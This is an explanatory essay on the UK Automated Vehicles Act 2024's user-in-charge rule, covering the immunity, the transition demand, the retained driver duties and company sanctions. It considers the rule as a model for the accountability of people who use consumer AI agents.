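# The UK user-in-charge rule as a model for overseeing consumer AI agents

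## The Automated Vehicles Act and the AI agents it might guide

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the British statute on vehicles that drive themselves. Under its most unusual rule, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" rather than a driver while an approved self-driving feature controls the car. The law excuses them from a wide range of offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives, and a company answers for the driving instead. The Act does not cover software that shops, books and fills in forms for private individuals, but the position of people who use such software resembles that of the user-in-charge. They hand over a task, stop watching, and may later find that something has gone wrong.

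### From driver to user-in-charge

British road traffic law was developed for human drivers, so when a car speeds or runs a red light, the police and the courts look for the person at the wheel. Driver-assistance technology, such as a system that keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, doesn't change this, because the person still watches the road and remains fully responsible. But the law does not suit a car that needs nobody to watch the road. Treating the person in the seat as the driver would punish them for missing hazards they had no need to look for, while simply exempting them would leave nobody responsible for a dangerous manoeuvre.

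The government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles gave this problem to the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend law reforms. The commissions published three consultation papers between November 2018 and December 2020, received 404 written responses and held more than 350 meetings. They reported in January 2022. Their summary, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), describes self-driving as a "conceptual leap" after which a human driver can no longer be the main focus of accountability for road safety.

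Much of the commissions' reasoning concerned attention. Respondents had pointed to the "problem of passivity". Human factors research shows that people find it harder to monitor a task than to do it, and once their eyes and minds wander from the road they have little ability to respond. The commissions concluded that the law should not hold people in this position accountable for failing to notice problems. They wanted the law to distinguish clearly between features that require attention and features that do not, and a public authority to decide which category each feature belongs in. To count as self-driving, a feature would have to be safe even if the person in the seat responded to nothing except a transition demand, the vehicle's timed request that they take control.

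Others had proposed that users do more. SAE International, the engineering society that defines the widely used "levels" of driving automation, suggested that users should respond to evident failures such as a tyre blowout. German legislation called for a response to "obvious circumstances", and French legislation for a response to emergency vehicles. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission rejected all of these as too much to require of someone who has been free to ignore the road. They noted that even fully engaged drivers often fail to remedy a blowout, and that a user who is hard of hearing or playing loud music may never hear a siren.

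The commissions declined to give a figure for how safe a self-driving car must be. Respondents agreed that it should be safer than human drivers but disagreed about how much safer, suggesting improvements from 5% to 75%. The commissions regarded this as a political question and recommended that the Secretary of State for Transport publish a standard.

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 had already dealt with compensation by requiring the insurer to pay an injured person directly, who need not prove that anyone was at fault. The 2024 Act, which received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, created new legal roles to settle who is responsible for the driving itself.

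Section 46 of the Automated Vehicles Act defines the user-in-charge as an individual who is in the vehicle and in position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorised user-in-charge feature is engaged. *Implementing the umbrella scheme for AVs on public roads* (Wright, Argo and Machin, 2025) sets out this definition alongside the other roles. The user-in-charge keeps some of a driver's duties, such as arranging insurance, and may have to take control after the vehicle issues a transition demand.

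Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company such as the manufacturer that answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives itself.

The licensed operator is the company that oversees journeys made with a no-user-in-charge feature. Such a feature is authorised to drive without anyone in the vehicle being responsible for taking control, so anyone inside is a passenger.

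A motorway chauffeur system, which drives for part of a journey and leaves the rest to a human, needs a user-in-charge, but a self-driving airport shuttle bus does not. A single car could have features of both kinds. The commissions gave the example of a car that drives itself on the motorway with a user-in-charge and then parks itself without one.

### How far the Act is in force

Most of the Act is not yet in force. Part 7, which contains general provisions, took effect on the day the Act passed. The official notes to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 explain that the rest takes effect on dates the Secretary of State sets by regulations. Ministers have set these dates piecemeal.

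The first substantive sections came into force on 1 January 2026. They extended an existing offence of tampering with a vehicle's mechanism to self-driving equipment and its software, and extended existing rules on vehicle parts to software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Most of Part 5, which creates permits for taxi-like or bus-like services using self-driving vehicles, followed on 15 May 2026. Section 93, which lets ministers require traffic authorities to supply information about local traffic measures, started the same day. Section 84, on civil sanctions for companies that breach the permit scheme, did not start then, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*.

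The law firm Simmons & Simmons reports in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) that from 7 January 2027, companies may use words such as "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous" in marketing to British users only for vehicles that the government has listed or authorised as able to drive themselves. Makers of even advanced driver-assistance systems will have to describe the car as a whole in other words.

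The user-in-charge rules, in sections 46 to 51, were not among the provisions that started in January or May. Commencing them now would have little effect, because a user-in-charge can exist only in an authorised vehicle, and the system for authorising vehicles is unfinished. When deciding whether a vehicle can travel safely and autonomously, the Secretary of State must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. The government published a draft on 17 June 2026, based on the standard of a careful and competent human driver, and consulted on it until 9 September. The minister Lightwood (2026) told MPs in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the final version should go before Parliament in 2027.

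Even a final statement will leave much of the user-in-charge's position open. The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026), expressly excludes the moment when the car hands control back to the user-in-charge, leaving it to other parts of the framework. The government also promises a further consultation on how authorisation will work. A separate call for evidence, covering authorisation, data collection, cyber security, enforcement and the investigation of incidents, closed on 5 March 2026, and Simmons & Simmons noted in late July that the government had not responded. Much of the secondary legislation under the Act depends on that response. In October the official target for full implementation was the second half of 2027.

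Anyone who proposes the Act's user-in-charge rules as a model for other technologies is proposing a carefully argued but untested design. Nobody in Britain has yet been a user-in-charge under the Act, and no court has had to decide whether the immunity protects one.

### What is on the road in London

London offers some early experience. Uber and Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September 2026. Wayve (2026) described the trips as "supervised autonomous rides", available anywhere in London except the airports, and said riders could switch to an ordinary car before pick-up. Every trip has a licensed driver at the wheel. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, which means a driver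 must be ready to intervene and stays responsible throughout the journey, even while the software is driving. The operation is also small. TfL said in late September that it had cleared modifications for trials of up to 15 cars, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

Two rivals are testing in London. Waymo (2026), owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced in April that it was starting autonomous driving there with trained specialists behind the wheel. Lyft's ride-hailing platform Freenow and the Chinese company Baidu began tests in the borough of Brent on 28 July, with safety operators on board. EconoTimes reports that the partners expect public rides in 2027 but have not said whether those will be driverless.

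Under the permit scheme that opened in May, a company can run a commercial service with no safety driver if the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency grants it a permit. A taxi-style service in London also needs TfL's consent. Wright (2026) reports in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* that none of the three groups had applied by 15 October. Under an accelerated timetable agreed in 2025, robotaxis should already have been operating in the city. Wright suggests that Andy Burnham's government has been less comfortable with the pace than Keir Starmer's was.

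London's politicians are also cautious. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) notes that fully autonomous passenger services already run in several American and Chinese cities but have not yet launched anywhere in Europe. The committee was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's roads.

These services will provide limited evidence about the user-in-charge. The person at the wheel of a Wayve car is a driver in the traditional sense, who watches the road and is responsible for the driving. A passenger in a future driverless taxi would have no driving duties. Neither is a user-in-charge, the intermediate role the Act created for an ordinary motorist who may look away from the road but must take back control when the car alerts them. Evidence about that role will probably have to come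 from privately owned cars, and it may come well after the first driverless taxis.

### Consumer AI agents

A consumer AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks for a private individual. UK regulators call this a "personal AI agent". If someone asks for help with home insurance, a chatbot might explain the differences between two policies, while an agent could collect quotes, fill in the proposal form, accept the terms and pay. An agent's provider is the company that offers it to the public.

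Meta's Muse is a current example. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, singled it out on 17 November 2026, the day after four UK regulators published an open letter about agents of this kind. Loosemore wrote that all the big technology companies had launched such agents in the UK or were about to. The agents may be used for more than shopping, and Loosemore is mainly worried about those that deal with public services on a citizen's behalf, where the consequences can be profound and correcting a mistake is different from getting a refund. As far as Loosemore knew then, no senior figure in government had published a position on how public services should respond.

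Products in this category can differ a great deal in how much they do unasked. In the insurance example, one agent might gather quotes and then show an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it. Another agent, given the user's card details and a general instruction to find something cheaper, might cancel the old policy and buy a new one before telling the user. If the new policy doesn't cover flooding, only the user who saw the prompt had a chance to notice before the purchase. The other user handed over the choice as well as the paperwork, and is much closer to the motorist who has stopped watching the road.

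A consumer's own agent also differs from an agent that a business uses to deal with its customers. When a retailer has an AI system handle refunds, the retailer chooses the system, sets its limits and gives it its task. A customer who gets a wrong answer is not in charge of that system. With a consumer agent, a private individual gives the instruction, and that person's name may be on the order when a stranger loses money through the agent's conduct. The two kinds of agent may deal with each other, one buying and the other selling, but the comparison with the Act concerns only the person on whose behalf the consumer agent acts.

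Parliament decided that a person who is allowed to stop watching a self-driving car should not be responsible for what it then does, provided that a company is. Should the lay user of an AI agent likewise be excused for what the agent does, if a company is accountable instead?

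## What a user-in-charge is excused from and still owes

Parliament protected the user-in-charge from criminal liability and penalty charges for what the car does on the road. The user-in-charge keeps most of a motorist's other duties, and the protection can end mid-journey. The rules are in sections 46 to 51 of the Act, which open Part 2, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*. People the car injures seek compensation separately, through insurers.

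### Who counts as a user-in-charge

Under section 46, an individual is a vehicle's user-in-charge if the vehicle has an authorised user-in-charge feature, that feature is engaged, and the individual is in the vehicle and in position to control it but is not controlling it. A user-in-charge who takes the wheel therefore becomes a driver at that moment.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission at first thought the user could stand outside the car, provided the car stayed in direct sight. Fewer than half of respondents on this point agreed without qualification. The law firm Burges Salmon noted that seeing a vehicle is different from seeing along its path. The commissions dropped the idea because they thought people who have left a car tend to turn away from it and do other things. They also thought a phone alert was a poor substitute for lights, sounds and vibrations inside the car.

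"Engaged" also has a legal meaning, which each feature's authorisation will set. The commissions wanted a feature to count as engaged from when someone switches it on, even if it then breaks down. Otherwise a user might be held responsible if the car lost power and rolled down a hill.

### The immunity and the line behind it

Under section 47, a user-in-charge commits no offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". This covers speed, steering and the use of signals and lights, but not the driver's condition or qualifications, so a drunk user-in-charge has no protection from a drink-driving charge. Section 54 confirms that the immunity covers dangerous driving, careless driving and the related offences of causing death or serious injury.

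This wording is Parliament's version of the distinction the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission drew between dynamic and non-dynamic duties. A dynamic duty requires someone to watch the road and respond with the controls. Non-dynamic duties are a driver's other legal duties, such as insuring the car. A collision creates both kinds. Stopping is dynamic because it requires noticing the collision and braking, while exchanging details and reporting to the police are non-dynamic.

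The commissions drew this distinction because they thought a person who isn't watching the road cannot look out for hazards, but can still check that the load is secure before setting off. The law firm DAC Beachcroft added a commercial argument that users who could be prosecuted for the car's driving would feel obliged to watch it anyway, and would have little reason to want a self-driving car.

British driving offences have accumulated over 90 years, and their wording is a poor guide to which ones a user-in-charge should be excused from. The rule about children's seat belts applies only to drivers, although it has nothing to do with driving, while the rule against stopping on a motorway applies to anyone who uses one. The commissions therefore suggested a general principle backed by two lists of common offences, which ministers could amend. They admired the simplicity of the French rule,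 which covers offences "resulting from a vehicle manoeuvre", but doubted that it would tell users enough about their responsibilities.

Parliament nevertheless chose something close to the French rule, with a general phrase, a few examples and no lists. Section 50 of the Act lets ministers change or clarify by regulation how existing traffic laws apply to a user-in-charge. Until they do, a court would have to classify any offence whose position is unclear.

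### Problems the car leaves behind

The immunity can also cover offences committed after the user takes over. Suppose the car turns the wrong way into a one-way street and the user takes control. The user is now a driver going the wrong way, which is an offence. Section 47(3) protects them if the offence results from something the vehicle did while they were its user-in-charge, and does not also result from their own driving falling below the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances.

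The commissions had proposed a stricter test, under which the new driver would escape conviction only if a competent and careful driver "could not have avoided the offence". Of 71 respondents, 54 agreed, according to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022). But the Bar Council objected that even good drivers do not always perform at the same level. A team at Connected Places Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre, described someone who looks up from another activity to find a collision imminent. That person's best effort may well be worse than that of a driver who had been paying attention, and prosecuting them would probably not make anyone safer. The commissions accepted this and moved to the more forgiving test.

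The insurer AXA UK worried that dishonest users might blame the car for their own mistakes unless there was enough data to show what had happened.

### The transition demand

A transition demand gives a user who may ignore the road a deadline for taking it back. Under section 7, the vehicle's equipment communicates the demand, and the transition period begins at once. Where a feature relies on such demands, the Secretary of State must set requirements designed to secure the following, so far as reasonably practicable:

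- anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities;
- the period is long enough for the user to prepare and take control;
- the car keeps driving itself safely and legally in the meantime;
- a further signal tells the user that the period has ended;
- the car deals safely with a user who has not taken over.

According to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, some respondents thought the whole arrangement was inconsistent with self-driving. The Motorcycle Action Group argued that a driver with a duty to oversee the vehicle is its responsible operator. The commissions replied that being receptive to an alert is different from monitoring. They used SAE International's example that a person can notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having monitored it. A user who isn't monitoring the vehicle relies on the alert being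 easy to notice. About one person in six has a hearing impairment, so the commissions wanted alerts to use vibrations as well as lights and sounds.

*The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, describes the interplay between automation and human control as one of the most concerning aspects of these vehicles for road safety. Yet the Act does not specify how long the transition period must last. International rules for automated lane-keeping systems set a minimum of 10 seconds. The commissions treated this as a minimum for those systems and declined to set a general figure because there was too little evidence. They expected each company to justify its own choice to the regulator. The government has since sought evidence on users-in-charge and transition demands in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*.

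The user keeps the immunity during the period. If the period ends and the user has done nothing, section 48(1) withdraws the immunity for anything that happens afterwards, provided the car issued the demand in line with its authorisation requirements.

Ignoring the demand is not an offence in itself. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission wanted the penalty to depend on the consequences. If the car parks itself safely and legally at the roadside, the user has committed no offence. If it stops in a motorway lane, the user could be charged with stopping there unnecessarily, and possibly with careless or even dangerous driving. As cars get better at stopping safely, ignoring a demand should matter less.

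Section 48(2) restores the immunity only if the alleged offence results from the car breaching the last requirement in the list above, that it deal safely with a user who fails to take over. The commissions expected regulators to require, at a minimum, a controlled stop in lane with the hazard lights flashing. If a car subject to that requirement swerves into the next lane instead, the user is not to blame for the swerve.

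Oddly, a user therefore has no immunity for a stop in lane when the car stops exactly as its authorisation requires, but does if the car malfunctions at the same moment. The exception partly addresses an objection from Kennedys Law, which thought it "very regrettable" to make users criminally liable when the car's own emergency strategy is inadequate. But it protects users only when the car falls short of what the regulator required, so they bear the risk if the regulator required too little.

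Several insurers said a self-driving car should never stop in a way that endangers anyone, which would avoid the problem. The law firm BLM suggested that the user's liability should return only when the car had finished its emergency manoeuvre or the user had taken over. The commissions thought it unrealistic to require every car to leave the active lanes, because some motorways have no hard shoulder and human drivers cannot always do it either. They preferred to rely on a legal incentive for the user to respond and a car that reduces the danger if the user does not.

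Incentives cannot influence a user who is having a heart attack. AXA and the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders asked for an explicit exemption for medical emergencies. The commissions found that existing law in England and Wales usually reaches the right result, but in an unsatisfactory way. A diabetic driver who loses control after taking insulin without eating can plead automatism (involuntary action) and be acquitted, but one who loses control after failing to take insulin has had to plead insanity. The commissions wanted reform for all drivers in England and Wales, and recommended a specific defence in Scotland, where the law had a clearer gap. Part 2 of the Act contains no such defence.

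### Parking, tolls and tampering

Three further exceptions in section 48 cover matters that remain within the user's control even when the car is driving.

The first exception concerns parking. If the car stops somewhere illegal and the user voluntarily gets out and leaves it there, the user loses immunity for that offence. KPMG, the accountancy firm, foresaw problems if a car relied on a digital map and missed a temporary sign. The exception roughly addresses this by making the person who leaves the car responsible for checking the sign.

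The user is also responsible for unpaid tolls and charges. The commissions distinguished between tactical decisions about a route, such as whether to enter a bus lane, and strategic ones, such as whether to enter London's congestion charge zone. The user is not responsible for the tactical decisions, but must find out whether the route carries a charge and pay it.

The tampering exception applies when a feature is engaged outside its authorised locations and circumstances because the user deliberately interfered with the vehicle's equipment, or knew that someone else had. The commissions imagined a user warming a temperature sensor with a hairdryer to switch on a system designed not to work in freezing weather.

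A user who makes an honest mistake about when to use the feature keeps the immunity. French law protects only drivers who engage the system in compliance with its terms of use, and some British respondents wanted a similar limit. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission feared that manufacturers would respond with ever longer terms. A clause might forbid use in heavy rain, for example, and leave the user to decide whether the rain was heavy or moderate. The Commissions wanted the car designed so that the feature would not switch on in such conditions. Their reasoning matters for any product whose maker writes the conditions of use, including an AI agent, because an immunity that depends on following those conditions lets the company shift blame back to the user.

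### Everything else a driver owes

Section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver, and as driving, for the purposes of any enactment, subject to the immunity. The user must therefore:

- hold a suitable licence and not be disqualified;
- be fit to drive, with adequate eyesight and within the limits for alcohol and drugs;
- have insurance;
- make sure that child passengers wear seat belts;
- keep the car roadworthy and its load secure;
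- give details and report to the police after an accident where the law requires it.

The rules on phones also still apply. Addleshaw Goddard's *Why is the AV Act important?* explains that the user must stay off a mobile phone to be ready to take control. The commissions recommended keeping the ban on hand-held devices but allowing built-in screens that cut out as soon as the car issues a transition demand. They also wanted an offence of sleeping while in charge. Regulations could introduce both, and the commissions expected to relax the restrictions if experience showed they were unnecessary.

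Under section 49, the law applies to users-in-charge as it would to a driver who acted as they did, but it does not attribute the car's behaviour to them when they did not bring it about.

It also covers a user who climbs into the back while the feature is on. They keep the duties of a driver until someone else takes over the role or the feature disengages. But they are no longer in position to control the car, so on a plain reading of section 46 they lose the status that gives them immunity for what the car does next.

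Roadworthiness was the most contentious of the retained duties, largely because of software. KPMG thought it unrealistic to expect users to have the skills to check code for faults. Transport for London gave the example of someone who hires a car for an hour and could hardly be responsible for its updates. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission recorded another example from the Faculty of Advocates, the body of Scottish barristers, in which a couple share a car and each assumes the other has installed an update. The commissions hoped that cars would eventually warn users about missing updates or refuse to drive without them. In the meantime, they kept the existing offences so that the duty would clearly belong to someone, and asked for a power to adapt them later.

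Parliament created a new offence for the most serious failures of this kind. A user-in-charge commits it if, when they engage the feature, it would be obvious to a competent and careful user that the state of the vehicle makes it dangerous to use in that way. That state includes anything attached to or carried in the vehicle. The offence covers only dangers that were obvious at that moment, so it does not require anyone to watch for faults that develop on the road.

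The commissions illustrated the need for a new offence with a case from the 1980s, *R v Crossman*. A driver was convicted of causing death by reckless driving after an unsecured load fell from his trailer and killed a pedestrian. Today the charge would be causing death by dangerous driving, from which a user-in-charge is immune. The existing lesser offence of using a vehicle in a dangerous condition usually carries a maximum fine of £2,500 and three penalty points, which seemed too light. The commissions chose not to leave such cases within dangerous driving because they wanted to tell users plainly that they could not be convicted of that offence while the car drove itself.

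*Criminal liability for vehicle use* sets a maximum penalty of two years in prison for the new offence, rising to five years if the vehicle's dangerous state causes serious injury and to life if it causes a death.

### Who must prove what

Under section 51, a user who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period after a valid demand had not expired. They must show that this is more likely true than not, which is the ordinary standard for a defendant. The evidence will mostly be in the car's records, so an innocent user may depend on data that a company holds.

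A user who admits that the period had expired but blames the car's response has a lighter burden and need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the car did not breach the requirement to deal safely with the situation. Section 51 places no burden on the user over parking, tolls or tampering.

The same section protects people who rely on an authorisation that is no longer in force. Suppose the authorities suspend a car's authorisation overnight and its owner sets off the next morning. If the owner could not reasonably be expected to know about the suspension, the rules apply as though it had not happened, so the owner keeps the immunity and the duties that come with it.

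### One motorway journey

In the following invented journey, Anna is sober, licensed and insured, and her car has a feature authorised for motorways and town streets. The example assumes that the transition period is 10 seconds and that the car's authorisation requires it to stop in lane with its hazard lights on if she does not respond.

| Time | What happens | Could Anna be convicted? |
|---|---|---|
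| 9:00:00 | Anna engages the feature on the motorway. | No. She meets the conditions in section 46. If her roof box were obviously about to fall off, she would commit the dangerous-state offence. |
| 9:10:00 | The car does 80 mph where the limit is 70. | No. Speeding arises from the way the car is driven, and she is its user-in-charge. The regulator can pursue the company. |
| 9:20:00 | The car issues a valid transition demand. Anna ignores it. | No. Her immunity lasts throughout the transition period, so she would also be safe from conviction if the car drove carelessly at 9:20:06. |
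| 9:20:10 | The period ends and the car gives its further signal. | Not for her silence alone. But section 48(1) removes the immunity for acts from this point. |
| 9:20:20 | The car stops in lane, as required, and a van hits it. | Probably. She could face charges of stopping unnecessarily on a motorway or careless driving. |
| 9:25:00 | Anna refuses to give her details to the van driver. | Yes. The duty to exchange details is non-dynamic, so the immunity never covered it. |
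| 10:15:00 | Anna has driven away from the collision herself and then engaged the feature again. The car stops itself on double yellow lines in town, and she stays inside. | No. Engaging the feature again made her a user-in-charge once more, with no transition demand outstanding. The immunity covers the car's choice of where to stop. |
| 10:20:00 | Anna gets out and goes to work. | Yes, or she could receive a penalty charge. She has voluntarily left the car in an illegal position. |

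Anna's liability is least certain for the collision. She might argue that the car stopped by itself and that section 49 prevents a court from treating the stop as her act. That argument seems weaker against a charge of careless driving, because the prosecution could point to her own failure to respond to two warnings. The commissions plainly intended courts to be able to convict someone in her position.

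Small changes in the facts would alter the result. If the car had swerved into the van instead of stopping in lane, Anna could rely on section 48(2), and the prosecution would have to disprove her account. If she had taken the wheel at 9:20:08 and hit the van while trying to avoid it, the court would consider whether the car had caused the problem and whether she then drove as well as a careful and competent driver could reasonably be expected to in that situation.

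## The companies that answer in the user's place

When Anna's car did 80 mph on the motorway, no court could convict her, because a company answered for the speeding. Part 1 of the Act determines which company that is and what the government can do to it. The company has to deal with a regulator instead of risking a criminal conviction, as a speeding driver would.

### The self-driving test

The government can authorise a vehicle only if it satisfies the self-driving test in section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The vehicle must have been designed or adapted to travel autonomously using one of its features, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally.

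A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". It travels safely if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low.

The monitoring condition excludes driver assistance, however capable. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) confirm that a vehicle does not travel autonomously if someone has to watch it and intervene to keep it safe or legal. The definition does not limit this to people inside the vehicle, so a company could not pass the test by paying control-room staff to watch each car's cameras, ready to brake.

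The result also depends on where and when the car will drive itself. The same car might pass for motorways in daylight and fail for town streets at night.

### The standard of a careful and competent driver

The word "acceptably" gives the Secretary of State a lot of discretion, but Parliament set two aims for the Statement of Safety Principles that guides the decision. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. Both Houses must approve the first statement, and the Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until it takes effect.

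The draft of June 2026 adopts the lowest standard the Act permits, which is equivalence with careful and competent human drivers. Under its ten principles, self-driving vehicles should:

- follow traffic laws and the Highway Code;
- maintain control at all times;
- predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
- adapt to road and weather conditions;
- behave in ways that other road users can predict;
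- improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group;
- interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
- interact safely with the emergency services, which includes responding to their instructions;
- drive themselves only within the limits for which they were designed;
- take account of the territory where they will operate.

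The last principle also applies to evidence. A company that compares its car with human drivers should use data from comparable places, and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Those drivers are harder to outperform than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

When the previous government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some thought it too low for machines that never get tired, while others doubted that the machines could meet it. The government's consultation paper rejects a higher standard mainly because nobody has a measurable definition of "better than careful and competent", and because draft international regulations also use "careful and competent", so a stricter British standard could delay the arrival of safer cars. ITS UK, an industry body for transport technology,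 supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

The government also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results, and collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a car on the road. The best figures in the paper come from America, where Waymo's own peer-reviewed research found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. According to the paper, though, results might differ for other companies or on British roads.

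Examiners can test a car's behaviour before it goes on sale, but not its accident rate, so ministers may authorise a car before anyone knows whether cars like it reduce deaths. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring the Secretary of State to monitor authorised vehicles and publish an annual report on their performance.

### What an authorisation must specify

A new vehicle model will have to pass two checks, and the government expects its Vehicle Certification Agency to carry out both. Type approval establishes that the vehicle meets technical standards, as it does for any new car. Authorisation then establishes that it can drive itself, which changes who is legally responsible.

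An authorisation can cover a single vehicle or every vehicle of a type. For each self-driving feature, section 4 requires it to specify:

- whether the mode of operation is user-in-charge or no-user-in-charge;
- how the feature is engaged and disengaged;
- the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle satisfies the self-driving test.

These details determine whether a person in the car is a driver, a user-in-charge or a passenger. If a car has several features, the authorisation must therefore make it possible to tell which one is on at any moment.

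Regulations will set general requirements for authorised vehicles, and the Secretary of State can attach further conditions to an individual authorisation. Anyone will be able to look up an authorisation, and the company behind it, in a public register. An authorisation has no effect until it appears there.

### The authorised self-driving entity

Under section 6, the entity's main duty is to take general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to satisfy the self-driving test. The company still has this duty after it sells the car. If Parliament changes a traffic law, for example, the company may have to update the software so that cars it sold years ago still drive legally.

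The entity must also be of good repute, of good financial standing and capable of doing the job competently. The Act leaves the details to regulations, which ministers have yet to make, but *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* suggests what they might contain. Unspent convictions for serious or relevant offences would count against the entity's repute. The entity would need enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life, respond to the regulator and pay any penalties or redress, though it might be able to rely on an overdraft or insurance instead of cash reserves. To show competence, it might submit a documented safety management system that assigns clear responsibilities to named roles.

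The financial requirement matters to users because the arrangement fails without a solvent company. If a manufacturer collapsed and nobody took over its role, its cars would no longer meet the requirement to have an entity, and the Secretary of State could suspend their authorisation. Owners could still drive the cars themselves, but as ordinary drivers with no immunity. A company that gives up the role, however, remains answerable for what happened while it was the entity.

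Regulations can also require the company to collect information and share it with public authorities and private businesses such as insurers. The regulations must state the purpose of the sharing, and anyone who uses or discloses the information for another purpose without authority commits an offence. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission wanted cars to record at least when and where a feature is switched on or off, a transition demand is issued or a collision is detected.

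### When the car breaks a traffic rule

The Department for Transport writes in its notes that the regulated company faces civil sanctions, and the text of the Act supports this. The department also writes that regulated companies "will assume liability for the way that an automated vehicle drives". That could suggest that a prosecutor charges the company instead of the driver, but nothing in Part 1 treats the company as the driver or makes it guilty of the driver's offence.

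Under section 44, a vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" if, while a self-driving feature is engaged, it does anything that would be an offence by an individual in control of it or would make someone liable to a penalty charge. This test requires imagining a driver, and the Act assumes that nothing can be proved about that driver's state of mind. Speeding therefore counts, because a prosecutor never has to prove that a driver meant to speed, but offences that depend on intention do not.

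A traffic infraction allows the Secretary of State to take several kinds of action against the authorised self-driving entity:

- a compliance notice, which orders it to take steps to make similar infractions less likely;
- a redress notice, which orders it to put right or compensate for the effects on road users;
- a monetary penalty;
- variation, suspension or withdrawal of the vehicle's authorisation, even if the company objects.

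Redress covers "loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance", so a car that blocks a junction could lead to a redress notice even if it doesn't hit anything. If the notice orders a payment, the person owed the money can recover it as a civil debt.

One infraction is legally enough for any of these measures. The Secretary of State can also suspend an authorisation on suspicion, while finding out what happened. A suspension could be costlier than a fine, because an authorisation may cover every car of a type. In practice, the government expects to start with advice and warnings, and to investigate only when the harm or future risk justifies it.

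Ministers have not yet made the regulations that must set a maximum penalty, so nobody knows how much a manufacturer might have to pay if its car drives at 80 mph in a 70 mph zone. The regulations may base the maximum on the company's turnover.

*Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* confirms that these sanctions "cannot result in criminal prosecution or imprisonment", and contrasts them with the strict criminal enforcement that human drivers face. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had advised that criminal cases against companies can be expensive, slow and uncertain, and that flexible sanctions would bring a quicker and more proportionate response. A drawback is that a human driver who kills someone through dangerous driving can go to prison, but nobody is guilty of that offence if a self-driving car performs the same manoeuvre. General offences such as corporate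 manslaughter remain available, but the commissions found that they left gaps.

The Act also lets a police officer direct a self-driving car to stop, using a signal that its equipment could reasonably be expected to recognise. A car that doesn't comply normally commits a traffic infraction. A car with a user-in-charge can avoid the infraction by immediately issuing a transition demand and passing the instruction on to the user. The user must then follow the instruction once they take control or the transition period ends.

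Separate inspectors will investigate some incidents to learn how to prevent similar ones. They will make recommendations but will not assign blame or impose sanctions.

### Lying to the regulator

The criminal law applies more directly to what companies tell the government. Officials cannot inspect every line of software or watch every test, so they depend on evidence from the companies before and after authorisation.

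Under section 24, a company commits an offence if it gives the Secretary of State information that is false or misleading in a way relevant to safety, or fails to provide safety information it has a duty to provide. Information is relevant if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The offence also applies to companies still seeking authorisation. A company has a defence if it proves it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Anyone who destroys, suppresses or alters such information to keep it from the regulator also commits an offence, and cannot use that defence. The maximum prison sentence for an individual is five years.

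Section 25 creates a more serious offence when someone is killed or seriously injured. Suppose a company's tests show that its cars often miss pedestrians in dark clothing, but it leaves the results out of a report that should have included them. One of the cars then hits such a pedestrian at night. The prosecution would have to show that the missing results would have revealed a heightened risk of that kind of incident, but not that the omission caused the collision. The company would have a defence if it proved that the omission no longer had any significant effect on the risk. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison.

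A company cannot go to prison, so the Act also makes people within it liable. Regulations can require each company to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits an information offence, that individual commits it too, unless they can prove their own diligence. The company's diligence does not protect them. A senior manager is also guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

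The Secretary of State can demand documents or require the company to produce a current or former worker for interview, wherever that person lives. Failing to comply is an offence, and individuals can be imprisoned for up to two years. Prosecutors generally cannot use people's answers against them, except in cases about lying or obstruction, so an engineer has some reason to be frank.

### The licensed operator

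A car with nobody ready to take control must also have a licensed operator, a company with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The authorised self-driving entity is still responsible for the driving. One company may hold both roles.

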